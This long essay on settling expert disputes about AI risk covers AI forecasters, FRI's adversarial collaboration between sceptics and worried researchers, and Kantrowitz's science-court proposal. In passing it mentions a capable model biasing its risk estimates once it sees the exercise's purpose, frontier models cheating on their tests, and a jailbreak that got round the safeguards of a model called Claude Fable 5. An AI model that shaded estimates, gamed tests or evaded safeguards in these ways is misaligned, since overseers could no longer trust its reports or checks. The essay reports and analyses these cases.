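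Averaging estimates from five profiles may reduce error much less than averaging estimates from five independent experts. With independent estimates, averaging reduces the variance of the error by 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible when all five estimates come from the same model, averaging reduces it by only 8%. Using models from different companies might help, although those models are trained on much of the same text.

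The case for using AI forecasters has become stronger as their forecasts have improved. FRI runs ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by AI systems and people. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no clear difference between the best systems and the superforecasters' median. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. It reports that models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, and that professional forecasters lead by a wide margin in contests on the platform Metaculus. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, and it admits that its sample is small. Even if FRI is right, a model's success on questions that resolve soon is no better a guide to its accuracy about 2100 than such success was for the tournament's participants.

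*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists discussed simulated experts at length. It identifies a circularity problem, because AI systems would be estimating the danger of systems built in much the same way. A capable model that recognised the purpose of the exercise might also bias its answers. Officials may distrust an estimate from a machine even if it is accurate.

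Jackson and colleagues favour combining the models with human oversight. Organisers could sensibly use the models for a first pass over the dozens of minor quantities in a risk model, and publish the full estimates and reasons. They could then save the human experts' limited time for the few quantities that most affect the result, and collect the experts' answers before showing them the models' estimates.

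## Running an adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, the people who disagree choose the question themselves, whereas in the persuasion tournament the organisers wrote the questions. The two sides design a test together, often with a moderator, and publish the result together. Since both sides approve the test in advance, the loser finds it harder to call the test unfair afterwards.

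### Origin and procedure

The oldest published adversarial collaboration that Isch, Tetlock and Clark found for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) was a 1988 project by Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Both studied how goals affect performance at work, but they had obtained conflicting results. People in Latham's experiments did as well with an assigned goal as with one they had helped to set, while people in Erez's did worse with an assigned goal. Edwin Locke, who had worked with both, acted as a neutral third party while they designed new experiments. Much of the conflict came from the instructions, because Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for an assigned goal and Erez's had only announced it.

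The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method and did most to promote it. In a project published in 2001, he and Ralph Hertwig studied a well-known reasoning error, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. When told about a woman who was once a student activist, many people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would largely disappear if people were asked how many of 100 such women were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Kahneman doubted it. Their joint experiments did not settle the disagreement, and each man wrote his own interpretation of the data.

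Opponents in an adversarial collaboration begin by writing down what they disagree about, since some scientific disputes persist only because two people use the same word for different things. They then design a test that both accept, and each side commits to a prediction in writing. A moderator whom both trust settles arguments over the design. The opponents publish the result together, whatever it is, and state which points they still dispute.

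Moderators can manage disputes and analyse data as well as chair meetings. Some told Isch and colleagues that they had paused discussions when tempers rose, or split the two sides into separate email threads and negotiated with each. One moderator analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that she could not favour either side.

### FRI's collaboration on AI risk

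In 2023, FRI adapted the method to the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which no laboratory can test. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, had all taken part in the persuasion tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and gave reasons that impressed FRI's staff or other participants.

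The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. To find them, FRI started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, then searched more widely, including at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch.

The work lasted eight weeks, from 1 April to 31 May. FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Most of the debate took place on a private online forum, where moderators stepped in when it became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

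Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. FRI also chose four questions for longer forecasts, which took about an hour.

The two groups' preparation was uneven. Before the project, the sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and other material on AI risk that the foundation's staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent programme of sceptical reading for the worried group. A sceptic could fairly object that Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had recommended many of her opponents, chosen much of her reading and supplied some of the experts. But any resulting bias should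 have made the sceptics more worried, and their views hardly changed.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median worried participant | 25% | 20% |
| Mean of the sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Mean of the worried participants | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Another had learned more about how often other species survived the arrival of humans. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as one, and one gave no reason. So at most three of the six were responding to anything the sceptics had told them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts,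 four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it is hard to claim that the group as a whole became more worried.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

FRI set out to test four explanations for the gap. One was that the two sides had never properly understood each other. Critics of the tournament, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had spent too little time on the case for AI risk to absorb it. At the end of the new project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. Worried participants could explain that killing every human is hard and that the case for AI risk rests more on theory than on evidence. Sceptics could explain that progress had been faster than most forecasts, that nobody knows how to align very capable systems, and that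 competition makes developers careless. Sceptics also argued that a sufficiently terrible outcome calls for caution even if it is unlikely, which worried participants seldom mentioned.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, and they are right not to claim more. They did not ask participants whether the other group had understood them, and some participants complained in their comments that it hadn't. A stricter test would give a judge unlabelled summaries of an argument and see whether she could pick out the ones written by people who believed it.

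The two groups expected different things to happen by 2030, which was another possible explanation for their disagreement. FRI estimated that the answer to any single question, such as the one about METR's findings, would account for only about 5% to 10% of the disagreement.

FRI asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median worried participant put the chance at 43% and the median sceptic at 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every worried participant. But the two groups did not split the same way over how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Across both groups, ten people thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some argued that an AI system able to transform the economy would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Others argued that people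 could only get that much useful work out of systems they had learned to control. Settling the growth question would therefore leave much of the disagreement about risk unresolved.

There was stronger evidence that the groups disagreed about the longer term. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI could cause over a thousand years: human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

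| When at least one of these outcomes occurs | Median worried participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

FRI's headline figures come from the last row, where the worried group puts the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, which would make the two groups' estimates nearly identical. Medians of separate questions don't have to add up, because a different person may be in the middle each time, but the discrepancy shows how rough these figures are.

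The two groups also disagree about what will go wrong, which the totals don't show. The median worried participant saw a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, 600 times the median sceptic's 0.02%. The sceptics were more pessimistic about a severe fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI, at 4% against 2%. Both groups think AI may well go badly, but they picture different disasters in different centuries. For someone deciding what to do this decade, the difference in timing matters more than the similar totals.

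The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But sceptics expected powerful AI later because they thought the remaining tasks would take a long time, as they have with self-driving cars, and that physical skills would lag behind mental ones. They also thought it more likely that society would develop such systems but not deploy them widely (20.4% against 4%). Most research on the accuracy of human forecasts covers periods of up to two years, so nobody has a track record that would justify confidence in either group's figures for 3023.

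The last explanation was that the groups have different worldviews, which shape more than their views on AI risk. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants thought about what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. Each side also believed that the outcome the other expected depended on a long chain of events. Sceptics stressed how many things must go wrong before humanity dies out, while a worried participant with the alias Yael wrote that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival requires many things to go right.

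Two people could agree that every step in an argument has an even chance and still reach opposite conclusions about extinction, because they disagree about whether extinction or survival depends on several things all happening. Suppose that five independent things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has an even chance of doing so. The probability of extinction is then about 3%. If five independent things must instead all go right for humanity to survive, at the same odds, the probability of extinction is about 97%.

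The groups also trusted different people. Worried participants gave great weight to the views of alignment researchers, but most sceptics did not. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not have changed their forecasts if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. One explained that these researchers had not convinced him so far, so a change in their views would not necessarily convince him either.

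The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) inferred these worldviews from what participants wrote and did not measure them separately. According to FRI's summary, it is still unknown whether the sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments would appear in debates on other subjects, or whether people who share that distrust make better forecasts. The sceptics also tended to meet deadlines and answer email more reliably, which led FRI to wonder whether personality plays a part.

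### Three readings of the small movement

If the purpose was to bring the two groups together, the project failed. FRI asks whether the project would have done better with fewer people who worked well together, more time, or in-person meetings. The project had no comparison group, so nobody can say how far the forecasts would have moved without debate.

Persuasion is a poor measure of success, however. People who already know the main arguments should not expect to change their minds much on hearing them again, so a small shift could reflect either good reasons or stubbornness. FRI's project also lacked the stage at which most adversarial collaborations produce their evidence. Latham and Erez ran experiments, but FRI's participants finished with a list of questions and have not yet had their test, because most of the questions resolve in 2030.

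FRI's choice of participants made large changes of view less likely. It selected people who disagreed strongly and left out those whose estimates fell between 1% and 10%, who might have been easier to move in either direction. The sceptics had also been through a persuasion tournament lasting several months and still put the risk below 1%, so similar arguments had already failed to convince them. Only two of the sceptics were subject experts, so the project provides little evidence about how a machine-learning researcher who doubts the risk would respond to a colleague who fears it.

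FRI probably described a deep disagreement accurately, but only as it exists between two particular groups. The good summaries suggest that participants were listening, and the similar forecasts for powerful AI rule out the simplest explanation, that sceptics merely think the technology won't work. Koçak and her co-authors, who studied podcast guests rather than forecasters, also found that the root disagreements were mostly about causes and forecasts. But FRI recruited one group largely through a foundation that takes AI risk seriously and the other largely from superforecasters, so an official should not treat 0.12% and 20% as the limits of reasonable opinion.

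### What 29 participants reported

Researchers in other fields seldom convert their opponents either. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 projects, most of them in psychology and economics, and asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. They heard from 29 people in 13 projects. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated, such as that the results had shown when each theory holds.

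No survey respondent said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. Scholars whose theories did badly may have ignored the survey, or they may have answered it but interpreted the results in their own favour. One moderator who had worked on several projects thought the evidence had not justified a complete change of mind in any of them, because both sides had usually been exaggerating.

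These figures aren't directly comparable with FRI's, because Isch and colleagues counted people who reported a change of any size, whereas FRI recorded the size of each change. Counting changes of any size would make FRI's project look successful, since 15 of its 22 participants changed their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error, but many of those changes were tiny or unrelated to the debate.

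The survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Every respondent came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. Two of the three researchers, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, are among the method's leading advocates, and Tetlock also helped to write FRI's report. Still, most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project of similar size, mainly because they had to argue over every choice of method. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those only in the right circumstances.

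The clearest benefit was to the research itself. Most respondents rated their joint project above their other work, and none rated it below. Moderators, who could see how each team would have designed the study without its opponents, thought the two teams would often have reached confident and contradictory conclusions. Several participants became more sceptical of published research after seeing how easily a researcher can design an experiment to support her own argument. Research on AI risk is open to the same problem when a company or a campaigning group designs its own tests.

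### Theories of consciousness

The most ambitious collaborations concern how the brain produces consciousness. The Templeton World Charity Foundation has funded five of them, and the best known compared global workspace theory with integrated information theory. Global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a large part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how densely a system's parts are connected, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

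Supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory agreed on predictions to test. A consortium that included neutral laboratories tested them on 256 people and published the main results in Nature in 2025. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, which they mostly did not find.

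Neither side gave up its theory. Each could argue that the failed prediction was not essential, or that the instruments had missed the effect. By then the dispute had grown worse outside the project, where researchers were not bound by the agreement between the two camps' leaders. In 2023, after early results attracted press coverage, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

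Another of the five projects shows how hard it is to find a decisive test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran et al., 2025) describes an experiment that involves three theories, including integrated information theory. According to the theory tested most directly, what a person is conscious of can change only if the brain actively samples the world, for example by moving the eyes or shifting attention. In the experiment, a moving pattern makes a stationary target at the edge of vision seem to vanish. Participants then sometimes look towards where it was, and sometimes keep their eyes still while a computer moves the picture so that the same image falls on the retina.

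The active-sampling theory predicts that people will see the target again sooner when they move their eyes. If they don't, that will be strong evidence against the theory. But the other two theories predict either the same result or no difference, and their supporters hold those predictions with less confidence. A success for the active-sampling theory would therefore be little evidence against the other two. Robinson and colleagues say this problem is common when theories address different things. To make a prediction, supporters of a theory may have to add assumptions that they can later drop, or choose a test on a side issue.

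They address this by running several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory. The leaders of all three camps registered their predictions in advance, along with their confidence in each, so that a failed prediction counts for more if its author was sure of it. A German laboratory with no stake in the outcome repeats the experiment, and the two laboratories analyse their data separately. Both laboratories and all three leaders must agree to any change to the plan.

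A collaboration on AI would run into the same difficulty. A worried researcher and a sceptic might both expect the next frontier model to cheat on some of its tests, so a study that caught it cheating would not help decide between their views. They would need to find a result that one of them expected and that would surprise the other. They could check whether they had found one by each registering beforehand how confident they were in that result. Speed would also be a problem. The consciousness researchers held their first workshops in late 2020 and were still collecting data when they published their plan in December 2025. A study of frontier models that took as long would report on systems that hardly anyone still used.

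### A joint essay and AI assistance

Opponents can also skip the test and write down what they already agree on. Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier inventions did. That November, members of both teams published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

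According to an AI-generated abstract of Kapoor and his co-authors' essay, the two teams agree substantially. Both apparently expect AI to matter at least about as much to the economy as the internet has. They also expect it to keep failing at some routine tasks and to remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability until at least 2029. Both regard alignment as unsolved, so they would keep AI from controlling critical infrastructure and similar systems on its own, require developers to be transparent, have independent auditors check them, and improve governments' ability to track the technology. Both also want to prevent AI systems from improving themselves unmonitored, and they welcome the spread of useful AI through the economy.

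They still disagree about the next decade. Kokotajlo's team thinks it could bring superintelligence and a radically transformed world, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect steady year-on-year growth. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why a middle ground between the two accounts is hard to find, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. FRI reached a similar conclusion about its own participants.

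The essay shows that people can support the same precautions without agreeing on how likely a disaster is, which FRI's single probability could not show. But people who agree on a principle such as independent auditing may still disagree about its details, such as who appoints and pays the auditors, as they have over the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The essay was not a test, so it gave neither team new evidence about the speed of AI progress, though its claim about reliability has a date and others can check it.

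Researchers have also begun to use AI to find ways to test competing claims. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) examines a dispute about how people judge crowds. People tend to overestimate the share of faces in a display that belong to an ethnic minority. The two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the minority in the display is also a minority where the viewer lives.

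Language models extracted each camp's claims from the published debate, organised them, identified the central disagreements and suggested initial experimental designs. The researchers refined these into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority's share, especially when that group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps became closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

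Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with one run without AI, so the language models may not have contributed to its success. They suggest that a model can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. That may be true in a dispute about faces, but in a dispute about whether AI is dangerous, some participants would regard the model as an interested party, or at least the product of one. It would be safer to let the models sort arguments and draft possible tests, which both camps can inspect, and leave rulings to a human moderator.

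### When the method works

The successful projects mostly dealt with narrow questions on which the two sides predicted different results and which an experiment could answer soon. Latham and Erez could vary the instructions, and the researchers who studied crowds could vary the faces. The method has worked less well when a theory's supporters can give up a failed prediction and keep the theory, as in consciousness research.

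Participants in the survey advised choosing opponents who are curious and respectful, finding a moderator both sides trust, and putting the terms in writing before starting. They also recommended including junior researchers, who have less invested in either theory and can do much of the analysis. Isch and colleagues add that if a theory's main defender refuses to take part, the organisers can invite a less committed colleague. This could be useful in AI, where a company's chief executive is unlikely to join a study that might embarrass the company. Isch and colleagues also suggest that journals accept such studies based on their design, before anyone knows the results, because a finding that both sides were partly right is less likely to impress reviewers.

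The dispute over Fable 5 would have suited the method in some respects, because the jailbreak could be tested in days. Commerce and Anthropic could have agreed on which models to compare, which tasks to set and how much extra help to an attacker would count as serious. An outside evaluator could then have run the tests under a moderator. If the two sides could not agree on a standard for judging the results, they could have applied each side's standard and published both answers. But they lacked a reason to cooperate. Commerce could act without Anthropic's consent, and neither had agreed beforehand to accept a result it disliked.

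A claim about 2100 meets few of these conditions, because no experiment can produce the answer. Opponents can still agree on questions about the nearer future and record how each answer would change their estimates, as FRI's participants did. In 2030, anyone will be able to ask those participants whether they changed their minds as they predicted.

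## Holding a hearing or a public debate

Opponents who won't design a test together, as an adversarial collaboration requires, may still be willing to argue at a hearing, where they don't have to trust each other or put their names to a joint result. Both sides can speak at a legislative hearing, but nobody there rules on which of them is right. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what journalists later called the science court, in which advocates would argue a disputed factual question before scientist-judges who had no stake in it and would issue a ruling.

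### How a science court would work

Kantrowitz published the idea in the journal *Science*. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) recounts that Kantrowitz thought governments increasingly faced "mixed decisions", which combine unsettled science with moral or political choices, and often had to make them before scientists agreed. Governments usually took advice from committees of scientists. Kantrowitz objected that committee members often had preconceived ideas and rarely answered to the public. He proposed separating the scientific question from the moral and political ones, barring anyone who argued for a position from judging it, and publishing the results.

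Allan Mazur, a sociologist, made a similar proposal in 1973 and later worked with Kantrowitz. Mazur quotes his original example in *The Science Court* (1993). Judges might rule on whether a certain dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers in a population, but not on how many cancers people should accept in return for electricity, because scientists have no special wisdom about that.

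In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination and a permanent group of judges. The next year President Ford's administration set up a task force with Kantrowitz as its chair and Mazur as a member. Its plan, which Science published in August 1976, was to try the procedure on a real dispute. A case would have gone roughly like this:

1. The organisers choose a factual dispute that affects a decision the government has to make.
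2. They invite interested groups to propose how they would argue each side, and pick the advocates much as an agency picks contractors.
3. Each side submits its factual claims. A referee finds out which ones the other side accepts and tries to get the rest reworded so that evidence could count against them.
4. In public, the advocates argue over the remaining claims and cross-examine each other.
5. The judges publish the claims that both sides accept, their findings on the disputed claims, and a list of points on which nobody has enough evidence for a finding.

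Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, wrote that the aim of a science court was to determine the state of scientific fact when an important public decision depends on it. The judges would come from fields close to the disputed one, since specialists in the disputed field would probably already have an opinion. Their report would have no legal force.

The task force took longer to decide how much of the argument should be in writing. Physics Today (1976) reported in May that the question was still open. Written argument reduces the advantage of a quick or charming speaker and gives each side time to check the other's claims, but cross-examination in person makes it harder to ignore an awkward question.

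The dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows what each part of the judges' report might contain. Both sides could have accepted that researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. The judges could then have ruled on whether this gave users anything that other models withheld. They might also have had to say that nobody knew whether attackers had already used it. Commerce would still have decided whether to suspend the model. The list of agreed facts alone would have been useful, because it would have shown how far the two sides' accounts were compatible.

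The idea still has supporters. Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* returns to Kantrowitz's proposal and argues that open debate exposes the hidden assumptions in scientific advice. It argues that debate also lets citizens question particular claims without having to accept or reject the advice as a whole.

### Why the national trial never happened

In September 1976 about 250 scientists, engineers, lawyers, administrators and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss the task force's plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as its most famous critic and, by Mazur's account, ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed one. Both candidates in the November 1976 presidential election had supported the principle, but after Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, the new administration had other priorities and the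 plan faded.

Kantrowitz thought the politicians and the scientists who advised them had only pretended to be interested. According to Jurs, he said they would not help to create "an institution that might not be easy to control". Presidents often neglect their predecessors' projects, so his explanation may be unnecessary. But he identified a real obstacle, which is that officials would have to set up and pay for a forum that might rule against them.

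Kantrowitz also claimed two partial successes. In one, the threat of a science court brought both sides together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and professional societies then changed their recommendation. In the other, the federal energy agency used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. He was the idea's chief promoter, and neither example was the public trial that the task force wanted. If he was right about the X-rays, though, a credible threat of a hearing can sometimes achieve the same result as holding one.

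### The Minnesota power line

The best-known attempt to hold a science court took place in Minnesota. Two electricity cooperatives planned a 425-mile power line from a coal plant in North Dakota to a station near Minneapolis. In Minnesota it would cross land belonging to 476 owners, many of them farmers. *Minnesota Powerline Construction Oral History Project* (Schrom and Nelson, 1981) includes a chronology of the dispute taken from a 1979 federal report. Officials held 48 public meetings in Minnesota, and the state approved the route in June 1976.

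Some farmers feared that the power line's electric fields would harm their health. They also objected to the cost, to having towers on their land, and to a route that avoided wildlife areas but crossed good farmland. They had reason to think that officials had made up their minds before listening to them. The state chose the line's corridor in October 1975, about six months before it ruled on whether the line was needed.

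Early in 1977 the new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court. A small grant paid for a mediator to negotiate the terms, but the parties never agreed on them. Meanwhile, the cooperatives won in every other proceeding. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) recounts that the state's environmental council had held hearings and rejected the health claims, and that the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld its decision. Construction began on 1 November. On 15 December the opponents agreed to demand a science court, but five days later they decided to support one only if construction stopped while the court sat.

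Alice Tripp, a farmer and one of the leading protesters, gives their reasons in *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp, 1980). She writes that the court would have considered only health and safety and would have had no legal power. The farmers would have had to stop protesting while it worked, and the line would have been up by the time it reported. She says the utilities refused to stop building, so the court never met.

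Tripp's account is partisan and not always reliable. She writes that the protesters never hurt anyone, but MinnPost reports that shots attributed to opponents of the line injured a guard. The chronology does confirm that the opponents asked for a halt to construction. In January 1978 Perpich authorised sending up to 175 state troopers to one county. Protesters kept toppling towers and shooting at insulators, and the plant began commercial service in August 1979.

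Both sides had good reasons to refuse the other's terms. The cooperatives had already won in court, and the estimated cost of the project had risen from $537 million to nearly $1.2 billion. A halt would have added to that cost even if the judges had then found the line harmless. The farmers would have given up their protest, their only remaining leverage, for a report that nobody had to act on. The line would already have been built by the time the judges could find it dangerous, and the farmers would still have had their objections about land and consent if the judges found it safe.

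Critics took Minnesota as proof that science courts don't work. Kantrowitz replied that nobody had tried one there. He was right that the hearing itself was never tried, since no advocate ever cross-examined another. But any such procedure also requires getting opponents to attend, and the attempt to do that in Minnesota failed.

Robert Banks, who had written the state health department's study of the line, drew a more limited conclusion in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (1980). He thought a permanent science court could help with narrow regulatory questions while the dispute was still among scientists, but could not resolve it once it had spread to the public. On his view, a science court would be a poor way to settle whether AI threatens humanity, which is already a public argument. If it met before the next serious jailbreak, it might work for the scale that companies want to use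 to score jailbreaks.

The Minnesota case also shows that a forum needs a rule for what happens while it deliberates. Construction continued during the negotiations, so delay favoured the cooperatives. In the Fable 5 dispute, delay favoured the government because the models stayed offline. Whichever side benefits from delay has less reason to agree to a hearing or to let it finish quickly. A short deadline would reduce that advantage, and the organisers would have to set it before they knew which side it would help.

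### Whether facts can be separated from values

Several critics doubted that anyone could remove the politics from a scientific question. Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions are significant already depends on political and value judgments. He also thought that facts only become important when people consider them alongside values, so a court that heard facts alone would be the opposite of what was needed.

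Mazur tested part of this objection during a dispute over power lines in New York. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes the test. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, had testified that the lines' electric and magnetic fields might be harmful. Mazur refereed between them and four experts who argued that the fields were not hazardous. The two camps had appeared in the same hearings for three years but had hardly ever communicated directly.

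He asked both sides for a list of disputed facts. Only Becker and Marino supplied one, and most of the other experts criticised their list as vague and untestable.

| Original claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| The fields can cause biological effects in people | "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, and nobody can prove that the fields have none |
| Fields from high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects | Nobody had said how probable an effect must be to count as likely |
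| No effect that is likely to occur can be shown to be harmless | To refute this, someone would have to prove that a hazard doesn't exist |

Becker and Marino then rewrote their list. They now claimed that people who had lived for as little as five years in the field of a specified line would be more likely to differ from other people in growth, biological stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. They gave examples of what to measure for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the four experts found this specific enough to judge, and disagreed with it. Another still considered it almost impossible to judge, and asked for the strength of the field and a complete list of measurements. The fourth did not comment.

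The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Becker and Marino had thought one of the experts believed that weak fields could not affect the body at all, but the expert told Mazur that he did not believe this.

The expert who wanted a complete list had good reason. Becker and Marino named about 18 things to measure. If researchers tested each one separately at the usual 5% significance level, and the tests were independent, they would have a 60% chance of finding at least one difference even if the line had no effect (1 − 0.95^18). A court would therefore need to set both the list and the standard of proof before anyone collected data.

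The referee faced a difficulty that also arises in disputes about AI. One clear case of harm can show that something is dangerous, but nobody can check for every possible harm to show that it is safe. Mazur and colleagues imagine a critic who tells a science court that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. The juice's defenders could only reply that the tests they had done found no harm. The judges could not rule out the claim, and some readers would start to worry about the juice.

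An evaluator who fails to break an AI model's safeguards has not proved that they can't be broken. A court could reduce this problem by ruling on how often an attack succeeds instead of whether it could ever succeed. If 300 independent attempts at a certain attack all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the attack succeeds less than about 1% of the time. The two sides could then argue about whether 1% is low enough, a question of values, and whether the 300 attempts were realistic, a question of fact.

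Mazur thinks his trials answer the objection about facts and values. He accepts that values influence all discussion to some degree, but says a referee only has to remove the obvious policy preferences that make opponents report different facts. He argues that shared or very subtle values do no practical harm. This seems right, if incomplete. He wrote the account of the New York trial with two of the people whose claims he had refereed, but he says they joined him only afterwards, and readers can compare the two lists themselves.

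Casper's point about choosing the question is harder to answer. Mazur chose the health effects of the lines as his topic and showed that people could discuss them without discussing policy. The Minnesota court would also have considered health if it had met, but the farmers had wanted an inquiry into much more. Many people would have taken a finding that the line was safe as a ruling against them. A hearing on whether AI could cause human extinction would similarly draw attention away from surveillance and fraud, even if every finding were correct. The organisers could let each side submit one question and have the judges answer both. That would have suited Anthropic and Commerce, who each had a factual question that favoured them, but it would have helped the farmers less, since no finding of fact could settle whether the cooperatives should be allowed to take an easement from an unwilling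 owner.

### Advocates and judges

Other critics disliked the courtroom format. An advocate tries to win, and may hide a weakness in her case that a scientist ought to point out. According to Jurs, the law professor Abraham Sofaer called adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth because it is designed more for fairness than accuracy. Others worried about the expense, or thought that a fair hearing would make unreliable conclusions seem valid.

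Mazur replied that the experts were already behaving as adversaries, but without rules. In the mid-1970s, hundreds of scientists signed a newspaper advertisement against nuclear power, and hundreds signed another in favour. Readers could learn only that scientists disagreed. In a science court, an informed opponent would challenge each claim. Mazur thought that even the adversaries' tendency to exaggerate might help by making the differences between the two positions clearer.

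Open letters and rival press statements about AI have the same defect as the advertisements, so the comparison favours a hearing. But cross-examination depends on access to the evidence. In a hearing on the Hugging Face attack, an advocate without the transcripts of the agents' reasoning could have asked OpenAI's witness good questions but could not have checked the answers. In such a dispute, a science court would have to require each side to hand over its documents well before the hearing, and examine the dangerous parts of them in a private session.

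Finding judges would also be difficult. Richard Talbott, another critic, pointed out that anyone who understands a technical dispute well enough to judge it has probably already formed an opinion. Scientists from neighbouring fields are a reasonable compromise, though a statistician or a security engineer may also have strong views about AI by now. In 1981 two legal scholars, William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg, proposed that American courts try complex cases before juries of college graduates or expert tribunals without juries. Jurs wants Congress to create a permanent federal court for scientific cases. Nobody had adopted either proposal when he wrote.

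Mazur eventually decided that a science court didn't need judges. Kantrowitz had run a few small hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York State and on the proposed "Star Wars" missile defences. In these and in Mazur's own trial, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. Nobody could settle any of the claims that remained in dispute, usually because suitable data did not exist. Judges could only have reported that the question had no answer yet. Mazur concluded that a referee and separate lists of agreed and disputed facts would give policymakers most of the benefit.

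This design would suit claims about AI in 2100, where judges could add little to the two lists except their own opinions. It would be less suitable when someone can get the missing data quickly. For example, a referee might have brought Anthropic and Commerce to acknowledge that they disagreed about how much the jailbreak added to what other models offered, but somebody would still have had to run the comparison and interpret the results. In such a case, the judges' most useful power would be to order a test and adjourn until the results came back.

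Mazur's evidence is also limited because there were few trials, supporters of the idea ran them, and participants behaved as they would in a college seminar. Professors discussing missile defence in front of students have less to lose than a company whose main product might be taken off the market.

Some opponents feared that the court would become too powerful. They compared it to the Church's treatment of Galileo, or asked whether a little-known scientist could challenge a supreme court of science. Others expected funders to abandon researchers on the losing side. Supporters intended every finding to stand only until new evidence appeared. Dropping the judges, as Mazur suggested, would largely remove the danger.

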